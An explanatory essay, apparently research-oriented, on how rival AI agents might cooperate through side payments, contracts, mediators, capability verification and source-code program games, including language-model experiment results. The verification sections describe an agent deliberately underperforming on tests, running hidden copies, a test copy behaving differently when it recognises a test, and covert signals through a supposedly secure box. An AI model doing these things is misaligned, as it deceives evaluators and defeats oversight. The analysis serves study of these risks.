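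A more serious limitation is that the model treats each side's alternative to a deal as fixed, but paying in compute changes what the recipient could do if it walked away. Kennard and colleagues partly address this with a version in which one side's alternative improves over time and that side has a limited budget for payments today. Payments can compensate for a moderate shift in power. A larger shift exhausts the budget and leads the two sides to adopt a wasteful policy, and a still larger one leads them to fight.

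Payments can also make agreement less likely when one side has private information. In the cluster example, suppose A knows only that B's alternative is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 20. Without payments, A does best by offering about 1.64 hours free, and B accepts 52% of the time. With payments, A does best by offering 2 hours at a price of 3, and B accepts only 45% of the time. At the free offer, A gives up about 0.7 units of value to provide B with one more unit through extra hours, but a full unit to do so with money. A is therefore less generous when it bargains in money, although the deals it makes are more efficient.

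### Promises that backfire

Kennard and colleagues let one side make a single offer covering everything. In many settings, though, each agent can make its own promises, and payments may then fail to produce cooperation even if every promise is binding. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000; journal version 2005) studies a two-stage game. The players first announce, at the same time, what they will pay each other for each possible outcome, and then choose their actions.

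One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which two players can each contribute to a shared project. If both contribute, each gets 2. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one contributes, that player gets −1 and the other gets 4. An easy solution seems to be for each player to promise to pay the other 2 for contributing. Contributing is then at least as good as not contributing, whatever the other player does.

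But neither player wants to make that promise if the other makes it. Suppose the column player has promised 2 for the row player's contribution. The row player can instead promise to pay slightly more than 1 for every contribution, including its own. Having to pay for its own contribution works as a fine, so the row player will not contribute. The column player knows this and contributes alone, because the payment slightly more than covers its loss. The row player ends up with almost 3, compared with 2 under mutual cooperation.

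*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives a starker example from a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The first driver promises to pay the second 20 if the first swerves and the second goes straight. The first driver is now better off going straight whatever the second does, so the second does best to swerve. The first driver never pays the 20, and the promise serves only as a threat.

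Jackson and Wilkie explain the failure by asking how much a player could get if it alone could make promises. In their dilemma, it could get almost 3. Each player must therefore expect at least 3 before it will give up its own scheme, but the two players can get at most 4 in total, so no pair of actions can satisfy both. The only equilibria (combinations of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own) are inefficient ones in which the players randomise over their promises.

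Only some prisoner's dilemmas have this failure, although *CoopEval* summarises the result as if all of them did. In the dilemma used earlier, where a lone defector gets 3 and its victim 0, a player who alone could make promises would get at most 2, which mutual cooperation already gives. By Jackson and Wilkie's theorem, cooperation can then survive, for instance if each player promises to pay 1 if it defects against a cooperator. Unilateral promises fail when exploiting a cooperator is very profitable and compensating the victim is cheap. A relative-gains fear does not change this comparison if both players have the same k and the payments count as power, because the fear raises the gain from exploitation and the cost of compensation equally.

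Yamada (2003), in *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments*, showed that letting players refuse payments is not enough to sustain cooperation in Jackson and Wilkie's dilemma. A player can reject everything the other offers, promise the other 1.5 for letting it free-ride, and end up with 2.5. Cooperation becomes possible when a player can make its acceptance depend on the other's whole set of promises. If the row player then adds a self-serving promise, the column player refuses all payments and both defect. Yamada found that this remedy also works when players cannot promise more than they earn, provided the offers lapse whenever anyone refuses.

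### Contracts that everyone must accept

A contract is an enforceable agreement on payments that depend on what each party does. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let one agent propose a contract that any other agent could veto. One example is the earlier dilemma with 3 subtracted from every payoff. The contract makes a defector pay the other player 1.5, and the payments cancel if both defect. With the original payoffs, a lone defector now gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and the other player gets 0 + 1.5 = 1.5. Cooperating yields 0.5 more than defecting, whatever the other player does.

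The contract in Christoffersen and colleagues' paper gives the two players equal payoffs in every outcome, so it eliminates relative gains and works for any k, although the paper was not about relative gains. In the repeated version of the same game, by contrast, fear raised the patience that cooperation required. The currency of a fine matters here too. If the defector pays in favours, its lead of 3 remains, so the fine must exceed 1 + 3k, which is 4 at k = 1 and 7 at k = 2.

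Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if agents can write sufficiently detailed contracts, every equilibrium without empty threats produces the largest possible total reward. But the proposer keeps the entire surplus, and everyone else is only as well off as with no contract. Agents that fear relative gains would limit how much the proposer could keep. In the opening example, if A proposed the contract, it would have to pay B 2/3, leaving B with a third of the 14 units. B's share would approach half as k grew. If B proposed, it could demand 16/3 from A. Christoffersen and colleagues also found that letting both agents propose, which may seem fairer, can bring back inefficient outcomes.

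They also tested contracts on groups of two, four and eight agents that learned by trial and error. In one game, a line of cars held up an ambulance that lost 100 points for each moment of delay, while each car lost only 1. The cars had no reason to make way unless the ambulance paid them. In another, agents earned points by eating apples that grew only if somebody cleaned a river, and a contract could pay the cleaner. Agents with contracts did much better in both games than agents trained separately. In the river game with four or eight agents, standard training produced poor contracts. This problem was fixed by training the agents on random contracts before they learned to propose their own. The researchers had designed the permitted types of contract by hand, and the software changed the agents' rewards directly, so no agent could break a contract it had accepted.

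Geffner and colleagues designed a protocol that needs no single proposer. Players add small promises of payment in rounds, with a cap on each round, and continue only while everyone agrees. In their example, two players each choose option X or option Y. If both choose X, they get nothing, and if they choose differently, each loses 2. If both choose Y, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 loses 3. In each of six rounds, player 1 promises to pay player 2 another 1 if both choose Y. After the six rounds, choosing Y together would give player 1 a payoff of 4 and player 2 a payoff of 3, and both choose Y. If either player departs from the plan during the rounds, they make no further promises and both choose X.

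The cap keeps that fallback credible because a player who expects the other to choose X loses 2 by choosing Y, and a single promise of 1 cannot cover the loss. Players wary of relative gains need a tighter cap. At k = 1, each unit paid in power is worth 3 to the recipient, so the cap can be at most 2/3 and the same agreement takes nine rounds. One advantage of the protocol over trading processors in small steps is that payments change hands only at the end, so neither side gains a lead midway.

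Geffner and colleagues proved that their protocol can reach almost any efficient outcome that everyone prefers to the original equilibrium, but it does not specify which of these outcomes the players should choose. They suggest a default, such as equal shares of the surplus or shares in proportion to what each player would have had anyway. Agents of unequal strength may disagree about which default to use.

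### How language models use contracts and mediators

*CoopEval* tested six language models on four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game about sharing the returns on an investment, and the traveler's dilemma, in which each of two sellers gains by undercutting the other. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The study ran every combination of models three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

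They compared contracts with other devices, including mediators. A mediator is a third party that acts for the agents who delegate their choice to it, and its action depends on who has delegated. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate and defects for a player who delegates alone. A player who stays out and defects therefore gets 1 instead of 2 and gains no lead, so this mediator, like the contract above, works for any k.

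Each model first designed a contract or a mediator. The players then voted for every proposal they approved of, and the proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. A winning contract took effect only if every player signed it, while each player could decide for itself whether to delegate to a winning mediator. Other runs used repetition or reputation. With repetition, models played the same partner and had an 80% chance of another round. In the reputation runs, they met new partners and saw how those partners had behaved in the past. In one version, they also saw how the partners' earlier partners had behaved.

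In the results, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates:

| Device | Average payoff | Lowest and highest model | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | −13% to 14% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 23% | 9% to 32% | not calculated |
| Reputation, partners only | 32% | 20% to 40% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 50% to 65% | 99% |
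| Mediators | 70% | 24% to 87% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 45% to 114% | 100% |

Without any device, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Contracts did best partly because they were easy to use once somebody had written a good one. The players nearly always signed the winning contract, and under most contracts for the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, cooperating was each player's best choice whatever the others did. By contrast, GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to a mediator even when it was in their interest. The trust game was harder, and the models other than Claude proposed contracts that made cooperation stable there only 50% to 67% of the time.

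The last column shows a simulation in which users switch to the models that earn more. All six models start with equal shares of a population, and the better earners gain share over 1,000 steps. With no device, the few cooperators disappear. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the models that misuse the device disappear instead, and cooperation becomes nearly universal. This result is encouraging for cases where agents pursue only their own points.

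The spread between models would matter more to agents that fear each other's relative gains. A score above 100% means that a model earned more than mutual cooperation pays, which in these games requires another player to earn less. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen averaged 1.78 points, although universal cooperation pays only 1.5. Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point that universal defection pays, though its results varied widely between runs. Over all four games, Claude and GPT-4o earned no more with contracts than with repetition, while the group earned much more. An agent that minded its partners' gains might therefore have preferred repetition, if its k was low enough for repetition to work. By the earlier formula, an 80% chance of another round sustains cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only up to k = 1.

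None of this tests whether contracts can overcome a fear of relative gains. The models were told to maximise their own points, and they almost never cited competitiveness or a dislike of inequality in their written reasoning, according to a classification by GPT-5.2. Full cooperation also gives the players equal payoffs in all four games. The contracts could not have compensated a player who gained less from cooperating, because they attached payments to actions rather than to named players. If both players in a pair cooperated, their payments cancelled out.

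### Testing for the fear

A better test would start with an unequal deal, such as the one that gives A 10 and B 4, and let the contract specify who pays whom. The experimenters could offer B payments of different sizes and record the smallest it accepts. An agent with k = 0 would accept the original deal with no payment. They could then repeat the test with a larger gain for A and the same 4 for B to see whether B objects to the gap or only wants a larger payment. An agent that is only bargaining could still imitate fear, so the experimenters should make some offers final and tell the agent which ones.

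A further check is to vary what the payment counts towards. In some runs it would count towards a later contest between the two agents, and in others it would only add to B's final score. An agent wary of relative gains should demand 1 + 2k times as much in the second case. At k = 1, the smallest payment would be 2/3 in the first case and 2 in the second. A model that demanded the same amount in both cases would not fit Grieco's formula.

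To tell whether an agent dislikes being behind or fears coercion, the experimenters would remove the later contest from some runs and penalize fighting in others. An agent that fears coercion should then accept the original deal without payment, while one that dislikes being behind should still refuse it. The test would also need newer models, because *CoopEval* used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and five models from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

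## Verifying each other's capabilities

Every division and payment worked out so far uses numbers that the parties may have reason to misstate. A cannot calculate how many processors would bring B level with A unless it knows how many B already has and how well B uses them. Verification lets A find this out without relying on B's word.

A might want to verify B's present capability (what B could do now in a conflict), its compliance (whether B is keeping to a deal, such as a limit on processors), or its intentions (what B would do if it could break the deal and profit). An inspector who counts B's processors once learns about capability, but has to keep coming back to check compliance. Counting processors doesn't reveal B's intentions, which are the hardest to verify because A would have to understand B's decision procedure and be sure that B will not change it later.

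### How better information makes room for a deal

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. Each thinks it would win a fight with probability 0.6, and each would lose 0.05 by fighting, whoever wins. Each expects 0.55 from a fight and refuses any smaller share. Their demands total 1.10, which is more than the prize is worth, so they fight. Now suppose a test that both trust shows that the odds are even. Each then expects 0.45 from a fight, so their demands total 0.90 and they can divide the remaining 0.10. An equal split leaves each of them 0.05 better off than fighting. Because their gains are equal, agents that fear each other's relative gains would accept this split at any finite k.

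The two sides can settle even if they disagree somewhat about who would win. A deal exists as long as their estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 1 plus the total loss from fighting, a limit of 1.10 in this example. Both could believe they would win with probability 0.55 and still settle. A more destructive fight leaves room for more disagreement. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a model in which war destroys a fraction d of the prize, so a side that wins with probability p expects p(1 − d). If war destroyed 20% of the prize, two agents who each put their chances at 0.6 would each expect 0.48 of the prize from fighting and could settle without any verification.

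Private information is one of Fearon's two causes of war, and Goldstein argues that it would be especially troublesome between AI systems and humans. Nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory, and there has been no such war to learn from. Bluffing also works better when the other side is already very uncertain. Goldstein adds that AIs and humans may analyse the same evidence differently. That should be less of a problem between two AI agents of similar design, but they too would have no earlier wars to learn from.

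### When agents disclose voluntarily

An agent that can prove its strength often will. Suppose B's chance of winning a fight is 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, each equally likely as far as A knows, and B can prove the true figure. If B always kept quiet, A would assume the average, 0.5, and base its offer on that. B would then do better to prove a figure of 0.6 or 0.7. Once A expects this, A would take silence to mean an average of only 0.4, so B would also prove a figure of 0.5. By the same reasoning, it would prove 0.4. B therefore stays silent only at 0.3, and A reads silence as weakness. Economists call this unraveling.

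In other negotiations B wants to look weak. If A fears that a deal would bring B 5 units when B would gain only 2, B has a strong reason to prove it, and A will take silence as a sign of the larger gain. B may have both motives at once, wanting to look strong when the two sides argue over shares and harmless when A is deciding whether to deal with it.

Unraveling can stop early if A does not know whether B can prove anything. In the example with five possible figures, suppose half of all agents like B have no means of proof. If B stays silent, A then estimates the chance at about 0.46, so B can hide a figure of 0.3 or 0.4 by saying nothing. Disclosure can also weaken B's bargaining position, since an opponent who knows the least B will accept can offer exactly that. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that in some equilibria of this kind of situation, an informed party is worse off than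 if it had no evidence to disclose.

### Disclosure on conditions

Proving a capability may also reveal more than the fact in dispute. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which country 1 offers country 2 a share of some territory, and the two fight if country 2 refuses. Country 2 may be strong or weak. It is also vulnerable in one of two places, and inspectors who assess its strength will discover which. Country 1 can strike either place whether or not the countries fight over the territory, but it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one.

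Suppose the territory is worth 1 and each side loses 0.05 by fighting, whoever wins. Country 2 wins with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, so it expects 0.75 from a fight if strong and 0.35 if weak. Country 1 thinks country 2 has only a one in five chance of being strong, so its best offer is 0.35. If country 2 is in fact strong, it refuses and they fight.

A strong country 2 could let inspectors in, and country 1 would then raise its offer to 0.75. But country 1 would also learn where to strike. If a strike lowers country 2's payoff by 0.15, country 2 ends up with 0.60, which is less than it expects from fighting. So it keeps the inspectors out, even though the fight wastes 0.10.

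DiGiovanni and Clifton remedy this by letting each side act through a device that can take account of the other side's device before disclosing anything. Country 2's device could reveal country 2's strength only if country 1's device is bound to offer a strong opponent 0.80 and not exploit the weak point. Country 2 then gets 0.80 instead of 0.75, and country 1 gets 0.20 instead of the 0.15 it expects from fighting a strong opponent. A weak country 2 cannot pose as strong to get the better offer, because its device reveals either the truth or nothing.

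DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each party at least as much as it could secure if the others punished it and withheld their private information. If one party submits a different device, the others withhold that information and punish it. Two agents, A and B, could use the same arrangement when discussing a trade. B could prove how much it would gain from the trade, provided A was bound not to exploit anything else it learned.

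The devices in this proof recognise only one exact set of counterparts, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a more flexible program that judges other programs by what they do. To keep two such programs from checking each other forever, each has a small probability of disclosing and cooperating unconditionally. If that probability is 1%, a cheat can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

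These assumptions are hard to meet. A must be sure that the device it examined controls B's behaviour, and the code may expose B's secrets as soon as A reads it. DiGiovanni and Clifton noted in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the necessary transparency. They also warned that agents trained by different developers might be unable to interpret each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly objects that revealing source code may be impractical and different implementations may be incompatible.

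### Inspections that reveal too much

States have no such devices, and an inspector cannot forget what he has seen. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this is the main obstacle to limiting arms. In their model, state B can arm in secret and state A can monitor B. Monitoring has to be thorough enough to deter B from cheating, but it must not reveal so much that A would rather attack than keep the deal.

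In a simplified version of the model, B keeps to the deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]R ≥ λG − m.

Here R is what B loses if the deal ends, λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds before A can respond, and τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not succeeded. G is B's gain from success compared with having no deal, and m is the cost of the attempt. With R = 2, λ = 0.2, G = 7 and m = 0.2, A must detect at least half of the attempts that have not succeeded.

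Suppose the deal is worth 5 to A, and an attack is worth 3 plus an amount that grows with what monitoring reveals. If that amount is 3τ, A prefers the deal as long as the detection rate τ is below 2/3, so any rate between 1/2 and 2/3 satisfies both sides. If the amount is 5τ, A prefers to attack once τ exceeds 0.4, so no rate satisfies both. Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring revealed nothing useful for an attack, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. They show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can arm.

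Their most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Thorough inspections would have covered Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office in charge of his personal security, which was also responsible for concealing the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons, as unraveling would suggest, but Iraq was protecting information about his security.

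Arms control has been easier where monitoring exposes little. Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were hard to hide, so spies and newspapers could monitor them. They reached no agreement on aircraft or land forces. Limits on these would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks had fallen.

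In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union first discussed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but both came to see these as too revealing and later agreed on narrower ones. At one factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without exposing the technical details of other missiles. This is strong evidence for Coe and Vaynman's argument, because the parties and the weapons stayed the same while the method of inspection changed. However, the Soviet leadership had also changed, and the new leaders were more willing to overrule their generals' objections.

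### When verification confirms the fear

Even an inspection that exposes no other secrets can lead to war. In the earlier example, A and B each hold half of a resource worth 10, and a fight costs each side 1. B may be growing stronger, in which case it would win a fight next year with probability 0.8 and could threaten one to leave A with only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. If A attacks now, while the odds are even, it expects 4. If B is not growing, A can safely keep its 5. If A believes B is growing with probability r, waiting is worth 5 − 4r to A, so A attacks if r is above one quarter.

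| A's initial estimate that B is growing | Chance of war without a test | Chance of war with a reliable test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 40% | 100% | 40% |
| 80% | 100% | 80% |

A test of whether B is growing makes war less likely if A was already suspicious enough to attack, and more likely if A would otherwise have waited. A benefits from the information either way, so it will probably ask for the test. If B is growing, it will want to refuse. But an agent that is not growing has nothing to fear from the test and may volunteer. If such agents do volunteer, A will treat a refusal as an admission that B is growing.

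*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which an AI knows whether a defender is strong or weak and can prove it to a possible attacker. The AI will always reveal strength because that deters the attack, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the defender is weak. The defender would be safer if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing in either case.

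Goldstein thinks AI development could produce the kind of growth that invites an early attack. Capabilities improve with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and AI systems may speed this up by improving AI systems. He compares the situation to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. He recommends both better measurement and limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. The numerical example supports doing both, since better measurement alone can cause an attack that a limit on growth would make unnecessary.

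B could also give A a reason to wait. Waiting would leave A with 1, so adding a favour worth 3 that B cannot take back would make waiting as good as attacking. B can give up to 5 without being worse off, because it expects 9 if A waits and 4 if A attacks. With conditional disclosure, B could reveal its growth only if A were already bound to accept the favour and not attack.

This remedy works if A fears coercion. If A simply dislikes being behind, the test result may lead it to refuse the deal unless it receives a side payment. At k = 1, an agent that gains 2 from a deal will refuse it if it learns that its partner gains more than 4.

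### Testing a copy

An AI agent can give its rival a copy of itself to test, which no state can do. The rival could run the copy on a machine with no outside connection, set it tasks, and delete it afterwards. It could also put copies through the same situation thousands of times, including one in which the agent would gain by breaking a promise. The results would give the rival some evidence about the agent's intentions as well as its capabilities, provided the copy did not recognise the test and change its behaviour.

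Handing over a copy is also about as intrusive as inspection can get. A could practise attacks on the copy until one worked, then use that one on B. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better monitoring would sharply increase the value of an attack.

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents, A and B, in a secure box, where they can read each other's code but cannot act on the outside world. The copies report only what the agents' devices have agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes everything inside it. The box can also erase the copies when they finish, so unlike human inspectors, they don't leave with everything they have seen. But a permitted answer can still carry a hidden message. For example, A's copy might report "no" when the true answer is "yes" to signal that it had found a weakness. Both agents also have to trust whoever built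 the box, and A needs a way to tell that B put in a true copy of itself.

### Neutral evaluators and cryptographic proofs

A neutral evaluator could examine both agents and report only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether their test scores are within 10% of each other. Coe and Vaynman point out that a trustworthy third party could in principle remove the conflict between transparency and security. In practice, each side may suspect that the evaluator favours its rival or that the rival has infiltrated the evaluator. The agents should also fix the questions in advance, because repeated questions can reveal a lot. If B's score is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, ten yes-or-no answers about whether it exceeds a chosen number are enough to identify it.

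Human organisations have already tried something like this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a rival reading such a report would have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. If the report gave only a yes or no, the rival also couldn't tell how close the call had been.

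Cryptography can reduce the need for trust. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) sets out a "commit-then-prove" scheme, in which a party irrevocably commits to secret information and can then prove statements about it without revealing it. B could commit to its program and prove that the program scores 70 on an agreed test. A would learn the score but nothing else about the code. However, proving this for a large AI system might take a very large amount of computation. The proof would cover only the program B committed to, which might not be the one B uses or the strongest one it has.

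### Counting compute

Computing hardware is easier to inspect than software in one respect, because large data centres take up space and use a lot of electricity. A rival may be able to monitor them from outside, as with the warships of the 1920s. For closer checks, the agents could attach sealed meters to their processors to record how much computation took place but not what it was for. Like the missile sensor, such a meter would reveal little beyond the quantity that the deal limits.

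The meters would not distinguish harmless work from preparations for a fight. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. An agent can run a customer service system one day and plan a cyberattack on the same processors the next. A limit on total compute avoids the need to tell these uses apart, but it also restricts useful work. It also does not restrict better software, which can make an agent stronger without more processors.

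### Hidden copies and deliberate underperformance

A test of one copy measures how capable that copy is, but not how many others exist. If B declares 100 copies and secretly runs another 50, A has underestimated B's workforce by a third. A might look for the processors that the extra copies run on. Suppose B could have hidden them at any one of 50 sites and inspectors visit five at random each month. They have a 10% chance of finding the processors each month and a 72% chance of finding them within a year. That may be too slow if B needs only a few months to prepare an attack.

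B could also perform badly on purpose. Completing a task proves that an agent can do it, but failing does not prove that it can't, so tests are better at exposing false claims of strength than false claims of weakness. An agent that fears the other's relative gains needs to guard against false claims of weakness. If B can complete 80 of 100 test tasks but deliberately stops at 50, A may accept a deal that it would refuse if it knew B's true ability.

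An evaluator could look for hidden ability by briefly training a copy of B on the test tasks. A sudden jump in the copy's score would suggest that B had been holding back, although the copy might just have learned quickly. The evaluator would need permission to alter the copy, which is more access than an ordinary test requires and would expose more of B's secrets.

### How quickly measurements go out of date

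One common measure of AI capability is the task horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In the METR update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. If the task horizon of the best available models doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, in three months. The agents would then have to repeat a measurement about every two weeks to keep it within 10% of the current value.

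A particular model would not improve by itself at that rate, since the frontier moves when developers release new models. The rate matters if B can replace or retrain itself after the test. If both agents improve at the same rate, the ratio between their capabilities stays constant, and old results can still be useful as long as the tests took place at the same time. If B passed the test three months before A and has kept pace with the frontier since, B leads by about 1.8 to 1 despite their equal scores. If the agents start level but capabilities double every 3 months for B and every 3.6 months for A, B would be 26% ahead after six months.

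The choice of measure can matter even more than the date. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures from work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Both kinds of figure may be accurate, since the extrapolations cover benchmark tasks and the company figures cover messier research. But if A measured itself one way and B the other, both could report honestly and still disagree enormously about who was ahead. They would need to agree on a common set of tasks before either saw the results, because afterwards each would have a reason to prefer the measure that suited it.

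## Agents that read each other's source code

Tests and inspections can show A how strong B is, but they reveal little about what B intends to do with its strength. If B is a computer program, A could look for B's intentions in its source code, the text that determines how B behaves. B could read A's code too, and each could base its choice on what it found.

Game theorists study this situation with program games. Each player submits a program, the programs read each other, and each then chooses an action for its player. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs, one per player, in which no player could get a higher payoff by replacing only its own program. In the paper's example, two programmers each decide whether to open some disk space to public use. Each would most like to use the other's space while keeping their own private, so they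 face a prisoner's dilemma.

The payoffs are the same as in the earlier dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. These become 3 + 3k and −3k when each player also counts the gap between their payoffs, weighted by k. The programs play only once, so neither can punish a defection in a later round.

### Programs that cooperate only with exact copies

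Tennenholtz's simplest program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If players A and B both submit it, both programs cooperate. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1 instead of 2. B can never exploit A, because A's program cooperates only with an identical program, which also cooperates.

A fear of relative gains does not weaken this equilibrium. In the repeated dilemma, a defector could exploit its partner for one round before the partner responded, and the fear made doing so more tempting. Here A's program responds before either side has acted. For any finite k, cooperation is worth 2 to B and any deviation is worth at most 1.

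The idea of a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is older than the term "program equilibrium". Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces it to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. Its weakness is that any difference in the text prevents cooperation. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment, which doesn't change what the program does but causes the original program to defect against the new version. Two developers who wrote their agents separately would have to agree on every character in advance.

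### Programs that look for a proof

A more flexible program would base its choice on what its opponent will do, however the opponent's code is written. Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues described one such program, FairBot, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. It looks for the proof in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so the system can express statements such as "this program cooperates" and "this statement has a proof".

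Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although each does so only if it finds a proof that the other will. This condition seems to create an endless regress. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report asking a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members to predict what two similar programs, which also cooperate, would do. Around 95% thought that the search for a proof would fail and the programs would defect.

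The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By Löb's theorem, whenever the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for a statement P, it can also prove P itself. The system can therefore prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only for statements that it can already prove, which is surprising because one might expect a reliable system to be able to prove it for every P.

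To apply this to FairBot, let P be "both FairBots cooperate":

1. Suppose P has a proof. Each FairBot would eventually find it, learn that the other will cooperate, and cooperate. P would then be true.
2. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, because it needs only the text of the two programs. It can therefore prove "if P has a proof, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
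4. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

Critch and colleagues also sketch why the theorem holds in a case like this. Logicians can construct a sentence that refers to itself and means "if this sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate". Suppose this sentence has a proof. The system can check that proof and combine it with the sentence to prove that both programs cooperate. The programs find this second proof and cooperate. So if the sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate, which is what the sentence means. This argument is therefore a proof of the sentence, so both programs cooperate.

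FairBot might search forever if no proof exists, so Critch and colleagues studied DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which checks only proofs up to a fixed length and defects if it finds none. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that two DupocBots cooperate if the limit is high enough. If the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A player that switches from DupocBot to a defecting program therefore gets 1 instead of 2, so both players using DupocBot is also an equilibrium at any finite k.

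### Small changes that reverse the outcome

CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule by cooperating unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Critch and colleagues proved that two CupodBots nonetheless defect against each other if the limit on proof length is high enough. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists and each program finds it.

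When DupocBot plays CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Critch and colleagues conjectured this, and Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved it in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Their proof swaps "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere, including inside the proof system. The swap turns each program into the other and every valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. The result is the same match with the players' seats exchanged, so the two programs must take opposite actions. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects. Duclaux and colleagues verified this and their other theorems with Lean, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

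An agent that fears relative gains has a strong reason to avoid using CupodBot, because at k = 1 the agent values being exploited at −3 and mutual defection at 1.

A worried designer might instead write a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will defect". Duclaux and colleagues proved that this program defects against every program once its proof-search limit is high enough, contrary to a statement by Critch and colleagues that it would cooperate with one that always cooperates. A proof of the "if" statement would make the program defect, so "I cooperate" would be false. The statement would then be true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists, whatever the other program does. If specialists can misjudge a program of a few lines, designers should not trust their intuition about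 much larger agents.

### The cost of finding proofs

The simplest version of DupocBot checks every possible string of characters to see whether it is a valid proof. With 100 possible characters, there are 10^200 strings of length 100, so this search is hopeless in practice. Lowering the limit on proof length does not help, because the programs may then miss the proofs they need. Critch and colleagues give the example of a CupodBot that checks only proofs of up to ten characters. It cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short. A DupocBot with such a low limit would defect against everyone.

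A program could search faster by trying likely proofs first. Critch and colleagues note that if the search begins with the known proof that two DupocBots cooperate, both programs can finish in a tiny fraction of a second. This works best between programs whose designers expected them to meet. No one knows how high the limit must be in general, and *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026) lists this as an open problem for mathematicians.

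DupocBot might also defect against a program that would have cooperated. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. DupocBot can cooperate with this program only if it proves that the search will fail, and that proof may be too long for DupocBot to find.

### Programs that simulate their opponent

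A program can avoid proofs by running the other program to see what it does. If two programs both do this, each will run the other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this problem with a program that has two steps:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate immediately.
2. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and copy its action.

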